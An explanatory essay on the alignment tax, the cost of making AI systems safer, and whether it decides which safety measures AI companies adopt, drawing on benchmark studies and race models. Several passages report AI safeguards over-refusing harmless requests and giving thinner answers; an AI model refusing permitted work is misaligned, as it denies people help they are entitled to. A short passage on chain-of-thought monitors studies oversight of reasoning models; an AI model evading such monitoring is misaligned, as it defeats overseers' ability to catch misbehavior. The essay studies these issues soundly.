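# The alignment tax and the voluntary adoption of AI safety measures

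## What an alignment tax is and why it is said to decide adoption

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability, money or time a developer loses by building a safer AI system instead of the less safe one it could have built. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people want. A common argument in AI safety is that the size of this tax decides which safety measures AI companies adopt voluntarily. According to this argument, measures that carry no tax or improve the product spread through the industry, while those with a high tax spread only when companies are forced to adopt them.

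Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, is the usual example of a safety measure that spread. It made models more useful as well as better behaved, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all built assistants with it by the time Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). By contrast, a company that pauses alone has nothing new to sell while its rivals carry on. As Leike points out, each day of delay costs the company money if customers would have paid for the unaligned model. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that developers who slow down for safety risk ceding their advantage to less careful competitors.

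The argument is based on the idea that safety is both expensive and a common good, as the machine-learning researcher David Krueger described it in a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. A company that lowers the risk of human extinction bears the expense but shares the benefit with everyone alive, including its competitors, so it has too little reason to spend enough.

### The definition and its limits

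The LessWrong wiki defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The baseline is what the developer could otherwise have made, not its previous model or a rival's product. Suppose a company could release a model in March that scores 80 on a test, but adding a safety measure delays the release until May and lowers the score to 78. The tax is two months, two points, and the cost of the extra work, even if the company's previous model scored only 60.

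LessWrong's definition of the alignment tax includes developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance as well as money. Wiktionary's is narrower and covers only reductions in the system's capabilities. The wider definition is more useful for understanding adoption, because a company that would lose half a year to safety work has a reason to skip it even if the finished model would be just as capable.

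LessWrong also describes two limiting cases. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, the system loses all of its performance when it is aligned, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. Real cases should fall between the two. A complete halt to new models comes close to the maximum tax while it lasts.

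An alignment tax of zero removes the reason to skip a safety measure, but a company may still never hear of the measure or never get round to adopting it. A company has a commercial reason to adopt the measure only when the tax is negative, meaning that the measure makes the product better or cheaper.

The alignment tax also depends on what the developer is trying to achieve. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 position paper, distinguishes three concepts of alignment in the machine-learning literature and argues that a realistic intervention can promote alignment in one sense while working against it in another. If that is right, a figure for the alignment tax means little unless it specifies the kind of alignment. A company could incur no tax in making a model polite and obedient but a large one in making it stay safe when unmonitored.

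### From Yudkowsky to Christiano

The idea is older than the phrase. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, presented it as a claim about development time in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, because it would need extra code and testing and could not always use the fastest method. He based this estimate on analogies with other kinds of engineering, such as building space probes that nobody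 can repair after launch, not on measurements of AI projects.

Wiktionary traces the first recorded use of "alignment tax" to a talk that Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF for modern AI systems, gave at an effective altruism conference in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He was describing a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. The published version, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), separates these two properties, since a system can try to help but fail through lack of skill. Christiano's overview slide, posted on LessWrong as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), makes the same division. Rohin Shah noted in a comment there that the tax on the slide applies to alignment, not competence. Work that only makes a model better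 at arithmetic is therefore not part of the tax.

Within a few years, papers on language models were using the phrase in a different sense. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2022 that they wanted a procedure without an alignment tax, because such a tax encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. By then the tax meant a drop in an existing model's test scores, whereas Yudkowsky had been writing about years of delay in building a machine that did not yet exist. Both usages fit the definition, but a small drop in test scores is weak evidence that the delay would be small.

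### Reducing the tax or paying it

Christiano's talk divided the possible responses in two. Researchers can reduce the tax, or somebody can get developers to pay it.

Technical research can reduce the alignment tax in two ways. Researchers can improve the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align until they are competitive with other algorithms, or they can find ways to align the algorithms developers already use at little extra cost. In either case, according to LessWrong, the aim is to make the additional cost low enough that developers would be willing to bear it.

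Getting developers to accept an alignment tax is social and political work. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* mentions persuading individual actors and helping groups coordinate so that no member bears the tax alone.

How efficient safe AI systems must be depends on how much social pressures can restrain unsafe ones. Christiano put rough numbers on this in an earlier essay, Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He measured a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same task. If safe systems are nearly as efficient as unsafe ones, modest pressures can close the gap. For example, researchers may prefer projects that they think benefit humanity, and regulation needs to hinder unsafe projects only slightly. If unsafe systems are ten times as productive, resources invested in them compound so quickly that, by Christiano's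 estimate, their owners' share of influence over the world grows by a factor of 30 to 1,000 in a decade. Only very tight controls could contain that growth, and Christiano doubted that countries would manage to impose them.

He concluded that society could probably handle a 10% gap but probably not a tenfold one. So raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency matters far more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and the last few percentage points matter less. The thresholds are guesses from a deliberately crude model, but the model does show that the tax need not fall to zero before people will adopt safe systems.

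### How developers train and measure models

These companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Later training, often called fine-tuning, turns the base model into an assistant.

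RLHF belongs to this later stage. The developer collects prompts, pays people to write good answers, and trains the model to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide a further round of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. GPT-3 and InstructGPT have the same architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data. They are unusually well suited to measuring a tax because the unaligned alternative exists and anyone with access can test it.

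A model costs money to run as well as to train. Each answer uses computing power, called inference compute, and some safeguards add to that expense every time a customer asks a question.

To see what a model can do, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. As Young (2026) observes in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, researchers mostly use the term informally and measure the tax as the difference in benchmark scores before and after alignment training. Young proposes a mathematical definition instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, in effect points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another, and that alignment training can shift the model's points by at most some distance B. The tax rate is then

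τ = ‖P v‖²

where v is an arrow of length one in the safety direction and P v is its shadow on the part of the space that the capability directions span. The most safety that a developer can gain with every capability held fixed is B√(1 − τ). At τ = 0 the whole shift can go into safety at no cost. At τ = 0.19 nine-tenths of it still can, at τ = 0.75 half, and at τ = 1 none.

The formula does not establish Young's reading of τ = 1 as the case in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. Squaring the projection's length removes its sign, so τ = 1 also describes a safety direction that coincides with a capability, where improving one improves the other. The rate therefore measures how entangled safety and capability are, but not whether improving one harms the other. Young does treat the favorable case separately, as a negative tax in which better capability "subsidizes" safety.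 The theory fits several earlier experiments, though Young does not count that fit as evidence, since other models of a gradual tradeoff would fit them too. The theory covers only lost capability, not money or delay.

### What counts as voluntary adoption

A company adopts a safety measure voluntarily when it uses the measure in practice and no law, regulator or court order requires it to. A published promise alone does not count as adoption, since a company can announce that it will test every model for dangerous abilities and then skip the test under a deadline. A company that runs the test for years without announcing it has adopted the measure.

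In the United States, some safety disclosure that was once voluntary is now required by law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recounts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) how his company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under the approach these laws take, developers must disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and must report critical safety incidents. Disclosure that the law requires is no longer evidence of voluntary adoption. Amodei also calls for mandatory testing by outside parties and a government power to block dangerous models, a proposal that makes sense only if much of the testing was still up to the companies.

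### A strong and a weak form of the claim

People who say that the alignment tax decides adoption may be making a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that the tax alone decides, so developers adopt every measure with a zero or negative tax and none with a positive tax unless they are forced to. The weak claim is that the tax is one strong influence among several. Measures with a low tax tend to spread further and faster than those with a high tax, but conviction, reputation or the fear of a lawsuit can lead a company to adopt a measure despite a moderate tax.

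Leike comes close to the strong form. He writes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards, and that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano writes that society can probably handle a gap of the same size. They disagree less than it seems, since Leike is thinking of a single company whose customers can leave, and Christiano of a whole society that can also regulate. Still, Christiano's second response makes sense only if the strong form is false or if companies can be made to accept the tax, because persuading a single company to accept it would be wasted effort if the size of the tax alone decided adoption.

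The two forms also require different evidence to refute. The strong form is false if even one company knowingly maintains an expensive safeguard that no law requires, or if the industry ignores a free one. Neither case counts much against the weak form, which concerns the pattern across many measures. The weak form would be false if adoption tracked something else, such as public pressure, and cost made little difference after accounting for that.

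The strong form of the claim becomes true by definition if, every time a safeguard with a high alignment tax is adopted, we decide afterward that gains in reputation or recruitment must have offset the tax. Researchers can avoid this by estimating a measure's tax before looking at who adopted it, and by treating reputation as a separate influence. Hardly anyone denies the weak form, that the tax matters, so it is informative only with an estimate of how much it matters, such as whether a 10% tax usually stops a safety measure from being adopted or only slows its adoption.

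## Kinds of cost and how to compare them

Whether a 10% tax stops a company from adopting a safety measure depends on what the 10% measures. It could mean a tenth fewer correct answers, a tenth more computing power for each answer, or a tenth more spent on developing the model. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike distinguishes performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes.

### Leike's three taxes

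An aligned model has a performance tax on a capability if it scores lower on that capability than the unaligned model. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with safety restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. A product can therefore have a performance tax even if the underlying model is as capable as before.

A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate answers. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken similar effort.

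A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned well enough to release. OpenAI took about nine months to collect the data, train the model and evaluate it for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. Leike warned that these savings would not carry over to every future model, since developers will need new techniques once models do work that people struggle to check.

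The same piece of work can impose several of these taxes. Six weeks of testing costs salaries and may also delay the release. Companies can also trade one tax for another. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it in effect accepted a larger performance tax to avoid a longer delay. It worried that people could misuse the model's skills in areas such as cybersecurity. To launch "both safely and quickly", it tuned the safeguards conservatively, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

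### Performance, cost and date competitiveness

Kokotajlo (2020) had already made a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready before they are or not much later.

The two divisions match well on performance and time but less well on money. Kokotajlo counts the cost of building and running a system together, while Leike's development tax covers only building it. Leike also compares an aligned model with an unaligned version of the same model, whereas Kokotajlo compares it with competing systems. A company a year ahead of its rivals could accept a six-month time-to-deployment tax and still be date-competitive, but a company level with its rivals could not.

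Kokotajlo uses imagined futures, which are illustrations and not forecasts, to show that the importance of each kind of competitiveness varies. If the first AI system to reach a certain level improves so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, a project that takes 100 days longer loses, even if its system would be twice as capable at half the price. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and the systems with the best combination of price and performance win. In a long political struggle between a few powerful factions, having the most capable AI advisers matters more than having cheap ones. A month of delay therefore can't be converted into a fixed number of points on a test.

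Leike argues that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable in some cases for AI systems that do alignment research, because these systems do not have to compete for customers. Delay would still matter, because the research has to keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

### What benchmark scores leave out

The usual comparison of benchmark scores captures only the performance tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

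tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

where both scores come from the same set of general tests. A negative result means that the model improved.

Sun and colleagues applied several kinds of safety training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. After the simplest kind, in which the model learns to imitate safe answers, its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 67.28 to 57.12, a tax of 10.16 points. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 71.07 to 70.00, a tax of 1.07. Its score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 22.90 to 24.58, a tax of −1.68. The average tax over the three tests is about 3.2 points, which would badly mislead a customer who needs the model to follow precise instructions.

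Some definitions rule out a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on the safety of reasoning models, counts a tax only when the reasoning score falls. Averaging taxes defined this way across many measures would overstate the net loss in performance, because gains would count as zero.

A benchmark difference also doesn't measure how much safer the model became. *Safety Tax* (2025) compares two sets of safety training data for reasoning models. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09% with SafeChain and by 30.91% with DirectRefusal, but DirectRefusal improved safety more. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must fall as the other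 rises.

Standard benchmarks miss much of what users notice. Leike points out that alignment training makes a model much easier to use, which the benchmarks of the time did not capture well. Standard benchmarks also miss over-refusal, because ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety training.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested for this loss. They gave harmless prompts that sound sensitive to four open models and to edited copies of the same models with the refusal mechanism removed. A separate AI model judged which answer was more helpful, and they defined the "safety cost" as the share of comparisons that the edited copy won. Refusals explained most of this cost on the hardest set of prompts but much less of it on the other two sets. The safety-trained models often answered, but with fewer practical steps and narrower coverage, so counting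 refusals alone would have missed part of the loss.

The benchmark formula leaves out delay and staff time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests adding synthetic data to a model's pretraining, counts both lost capability and complexity of implementation as part of the safety tax. Developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits into their existing training process than one that requires new algorithms.

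### Converting a lower score into computing power

A two-point drop on a test is hard to compare with a sum of money. Leike therefore suggests measuring the tax as the percentage of extra inference compute the aligned model needs to make up the loss.

A simple way to spend more compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match the quality of one from the unaligned model, each task takes twice as much compute, a tax of 100%.

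Now suppose that the aligned model matches the unaligned one on 90% of tasks and needs four answers on the other 10%. If one answer costs 1, the average cost per task is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

which is a tax of 30%. Leike's post says 40%, from multiplying 4 by 10%. But that counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would also have written one. The same method would give a tax of 200% for always sampling two. A figure of 40% would be right if the model wrote one answer to every task and then four more on the difficult tenth. In general, if a share p of tasks needs n answers, the tax is p(n − 1), plus whatever it costs to run the reward model.

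OpenAI found a more recent version of this tradeoff when it studied how to supervise reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. A second model can read that reasoning and look for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more inference compute, and OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax". It uses the same name for the small loss of capability that results if it holds compute constant, so the same tradeoff can be expressed in either compute or capability. OpenAI's comparison leaves out the extra time that users spend waiting.

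The conversion works only if more compute can recover the lost performance, and sometimes it cannot. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that when the reward model is imperfect, best-of-n sampling can improve accuracy at first and then reduce it as n grows, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a bad one that scores well. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that the method is optimal under mild conditions if properly tuned, but it measures success by how often an answer wins a head-to-head comparison, not by the answer's expected quality. Neither result guarantees that a developer can recover all the lost performance. If a safeguard blocks a harmless request every time, no number of attempts will help, and the compute tax for that request is infinite.

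How much a percentage tax adds also depends on what it is a percentage of. In one of Leike's examples, AI systems do alignment work that would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax. A 1,000% tax on that work would raise its cost to only 11% of the budget.

A company can estimate the cost of delay in money, though not in compute. If a new model would earn $50 million a month and its successor will replace it on a fixed date, a two-month delay costs $100 million in lost earnings. The cost is smaller if customers wait and buy later, and larger if they sign up with a competitor and stay there.

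### How the choice of baseline changes the tax

All these measures require a less safe alternative for comparison, and researchers do not always choose the same one. Sun and colleagues' formula starts from a pretrained model, but their experiments start from "Instruct" models, whose makers had already trained them to follow instructions. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses Instruct models as the starting point for its experiments. Results like these show the alignment tax of an additional round of training, which may be very different from the tax of turning a pretrained model into a safe assistant.

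The alignment tax can change greatly with the model used for comparison. Suppose a company's chat model handles 82 out of 100 typical requests well. The raw pretrained model behind it handles 40 well, and a rival's product handles 78. A "helpful-only" version, which the company trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, handles 85. The tax is −42 points against the pretrained model, 3 points against the helpful-only model and −4 points against the rival.

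The helpful-only model is usually the best baseline for studying adoption. A company that wanted to sell an assistant would have trained it to follow instructions even if the company didn't care about safety, so comparing the product with the raw pretrained model wrongly counts the gains from that training as benefits of safety. Anthropic makes helpful-only versions of its models to test them for dangerous abilities, but outside researchers rarely have access to them. The edited models that Yoon and colleagues used are an imperfect substitute, because removing the refusal mechanism could also affect other abilities.

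According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so comparing them gives an unusually clean measure of the alignment tax. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 52.3%, and Fable 5, the previous version of Fable, scored 42.0%. Fable 5.1 therefore shows a tax of 5.1 points against Mythos 5.1, but gains of 3.5 points over Opus 5 and 13.8 over Fable 5.

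Only the comparison with Mythos measures a tax, and Anthropic attributes that gap to an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards. The gap's exact size is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. The 5.1 points also reflect only the effect of the stricter safeguards, since Mythos has some safeguards too and both models went through the same training. Outsiders would have struggled to make this comparison. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the original Fable 5 because its safeguards passed some test tasks to a weaker model.

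Customers care more about the rival's product than about a helpful-only model they cannot buy. Leike notes that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two image generators with fewer restrictions, became more widely used than DALL·E 2, but adds that they also differed from it in other ways. Comparing a model with a rival's can help predict whether customers will leave, but it cannot measure how much of the difference between the two is due to safety.

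### Who bears the cost, and how often

Users bear some of the cost. When a safeguard blocks a harmless request, the user goes without an answer, and the developer loses money only if the user complains, spends less or leaves. Some users lose more than others. Yoon and colleagues tested their prompts in English and five other languages and found that the safety cost was generally higher outside English. In most cases, speakers of those languages also got weaker protection from harmful answers. On one model, Qwen3, the cost looked low for some languages only because the model's safety training often failed to take effect in them.

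Other costs fall on people who do not use the product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. The two models have the same price per token (a short piece of text), so for a laboratory that has only Fable, the safeguards mean blocked requests and time spent applying, not a higher price. If this delays a medical discovery, most of the loss falls on patients. A safeguard can therefore have a small cost for the company and a large one for society, and the claim that the tax decides adoption is about the company's costs.

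It also matters whether a safety measure's burden arises once for each model or every time somebody uses it. Sun and colleagues developed a safety training method that protects a model's existing abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes and lowered the IFEval score by 7.0 points. The new method took 2 hours 56 minutes and lowered it by 1.3 points, although the model did slightly worse on a test of resisting harmful requests. The extra 67 minutes are spent once, whereas users would have noticed the greater loss of ability for as long as the model was in service.

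A safeguard that checks every request has the opposite pattern. Suppose a company can either spend $10 million on better safety training or run a checking model that costs a tenth of a cent per query. The two cost the same after 10 billion queries. A company that handles a billion queries a day reaches that point in ten days, so the training is much cheaper for it, even if it has to repeat the work for each new model. A company that handles a million a day would take 27 years, so it should choose the checking model.

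## The argument from competition, premise by premise

A company does not reject a safety measure merely because the measure costs something. The claim that the alignment tax decides adoption depends on an argument about competition:

1. Safety measures differ in cost.
2. Developers bear most of the cost of a measure but only part of the harm it prevents.
3. Customers and investors move to rivals that skip the cost.
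4. Therefore, developers adopt only the measures that are cheap.

The three premises are roughly right, but the conclusion follows only with a further assumption about how much each safety measure benefits the developer that adopts it.

### Safety measures differ in cost

Hardly anyone disputes this premise. The best objection is that the same measure can cost some companies more than others. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that safety research has high upfront costs and that much of what one company learns spills over to others. The first company to develop a safeguard may therefore pay a great deal for it while later ones copy it cheaply, which gives each company a reason to wait for another to go first.

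The alignment tax also depends on what else the company could have done with its resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. More computing power for safety means either worse service or slower progress. If a developer already spends most of its computing power on capability research, giving some of it up for the same safety work delays it less than it would delay others. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which offsets part of the loss.

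These complications mean that an estimate of the tax has to specify the company and the date. They do not undermine the premise, because a company deciding whether to adopt a measure cares about the tax it would face at that time.

### Developers bear only part of the harm

Safety is a common good, as Krueger argued, and it can be worth far more to society than to a company, because no company can charge everyone whose risk it reduces. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified, even if the welfare of future generations were given no weight.

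Liability law makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the damage. According to Trout, studies of environmental accidents have found strong evidence that this limit makes companies less careful. For a large company, the limit matters mainly in catastrophes.

The best objection to this premise is that a large enough catastrophe would also destroy the company that caused it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its executives and shareholders would face those risks too, so they would seem to have a strong reason to be careful.

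Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a reply. Suppose two competitors are close to deploying a very powerful AI system. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system turns out to be safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both competitors suffer a loss D. Assuming that the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

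deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares them, and deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. With π = 0.9 and I = $10 billion, each competitor prefers to go first once the prize exceeds about $11 billion. If D is $200 billion, however, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds about $33 billion. Between those two figures, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both competitors race despite an expected loss. Raising D to $2 trillion deters neither competitor and widens the region by raising its upper limit to about $233 billion.

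The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If a company's restraint would lead to a later and safer deployment, D no longer cancels, and a larger disaster gives the company more reason to wait. The cancellation also fails if the company thinks it is more careful than its rival, but then a larger disaster gives it more reason to hurry. If it puts the chance of safety at 90% for its own system and 80% for the rival's, and D is $200 billion, it will value deploying first by an extra $20 billion.

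So the prospect of dying in a catastrophe encourages a company to adopt a safety measure only to the extent that the company's own choice changes the risk. The company still has some reason to prevent accidents that only its own system could cause.

### Customers and investors can leave

Companies' responses to complaints give some support to Leike's remark that customers may switch to less restricted products. In September 2026, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models that addressed criticism of their cost, their data sharing and their refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work. Neither fact shows how many customers would have left, but Anthropic evidently thought the complaints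 justified an update.

The main objection to this premise is that customers also want some kinds of safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Trout notes that when products are close substitutes, companies may even compete for customers by making their products safer than is economically efficient.

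The reply is that customers mostly pay for their own safety. Trout argues that market forces do much more to prevent accidents that harm the customer than accidents that harm third parties. A hospital has good reason to avoid a model that leaks patient records, but little commercial reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Even when customers would benefit from a safer product, they may not be able to tell which one is safer, and companies then tend to take too little care.

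Business customers also weigh safety against other priorities. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes them as increasingly interested in reliability and security. But in the firm's survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%).

Investors can apply similar pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as playing down, in its stock-market filing, its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In this interpretation, Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can take over the work of improving AI.

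But investors have only limited power over safety policy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will keep control through a special class of shares, and the company has $131 billion on hand. It could therefore afford many safeguards that its shareholders dislike. But it has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, so it can't go long without growing revenue or new capital. Investors therefore have more influence over a measure that threatens years of growth than over one that costs a few million dollars.

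### When a developer gains from adopting a measure

A developer that cares only about its own interests adopts a measure if its own benefit exceeds the tax. In symbols, it adopts if

s × Δp × L + m > c

where L is the loss from an accident, Δp is the amount by which the measure lowers the accident's probability, s is the share of the loss that the developer would bear, m is any other benefit to the developer, such as easier recruitment, and c is the tax converted into money.

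Suppose that a measure lowers the chance of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point. The developer would bear a tenth of the loss, and there are no other benefits. Society gains

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

and the developer gains a tenth of that, $0.1 billion. If the measure costs $0.3 billion, the developer skips it, even though society would have come out $0.7 billion ahead. If it costs $0.05 billion, the developer adopts it without anyone forcing it to. Every measure of this kind that costs between $0.1 billion and $1 billion is worth having but goes unused.

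The developer might bear only a tenth of the loss because it is worth $10 billion and cannot lose more than that. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, the measure would be worth $10 billion to society but still only $0.1 billion to the developer. A judgment-proof company therefore has no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion accident than an equally likely $100 billion one.

The rule also shows when cost alone decides adoption. If the developer gains almost nothing from any safety measure, it adopts only those with a zero or negative tax, which is the strong form of the claim. If it gains about the same from every measure, say $0.1 billion, it adopts everything cheaper than that and nothing more expensive.

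If the private benefits of safety measures vary widely, ranking the measures by cost does not predict which ones a developer will adopt. Suppose one safeguard costs $50 million and saves the developer $20 million in expected losses, while another costs $300 million and protects it from lawsuits with an expected cost of $500 million. The developer would adopt the more expensive safeguard and skip the cheaper one. The argument from competition therefore needs a further assumption, that private benefits are small or similar across measures. This assumption is most plausible for measures against rare disasters that would mainly hurt third parties, and least plausible for measures against everyday failures that annoy customers.

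Competitors also affect the cost side of the rule. Suppose that $0.25 billion of the $0.3 billion cost is profit lost when customers leave for less careful rivals. If a law made every company adopt the measure, those customers would have no reason to leave, and the cost to each company would fall to $0.05 billion. Every company would then be better off with the law than without it. But none would adopt the measure voluntarily, because a company that skipped it while the others adopted it could take their customers.

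This helps explain why an AI company might ask for regulation while continuing to race. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such requests may be partly self-interested, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

### How rivals respond to each other

Economists have built formal models of AI races to work out what happens when each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Most of these models are about speed, so they apply mainly to the time-to-deployment tax.

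*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As in Tan's model, a company that drops out would still suffer any disaster its rivals cause.

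In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effects of two of the premises. Companies in the model race too fast partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates and partly because each wants to win a commercial prize before its rivals. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

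The contest for the prize accounts for an average of 65% of that difference in risk. The figure is averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, because the contest's share depends on which one Gan removes first. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%, and unshared harm becomes the larger cause.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make companies race that fast, but it cannot show that real companies race because of the prize.

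The two models differ on how much one company can achieve by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that a credible commitment to move more slowly leads competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's calibration, rivals slow down only partially, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided and may not reinforce restraint.

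*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the strongest formal challenge to the argument from competition, because the companies in its model care only about profit and still sometimes hold back. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, independent pace. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company can see the other's progress and respond to it.

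When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but "pacing" is, meaning that companies level with each other advance no faster than safety knowledge does. In between, either outcome can persist, so what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do.

A simplified comparison shows why restraint can be profitable. Suppose that full-speed development by both companies would raise their profits by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at 60% of full speed. Pacing development to match safety knowledge gives up 40% of that growth, or four percentage points a year. Racing together is then worse for both companies than pacing together if it carries an effective risk of disaster above 4% a year. Even then, one company might gain by pulling ahead while the other paces.

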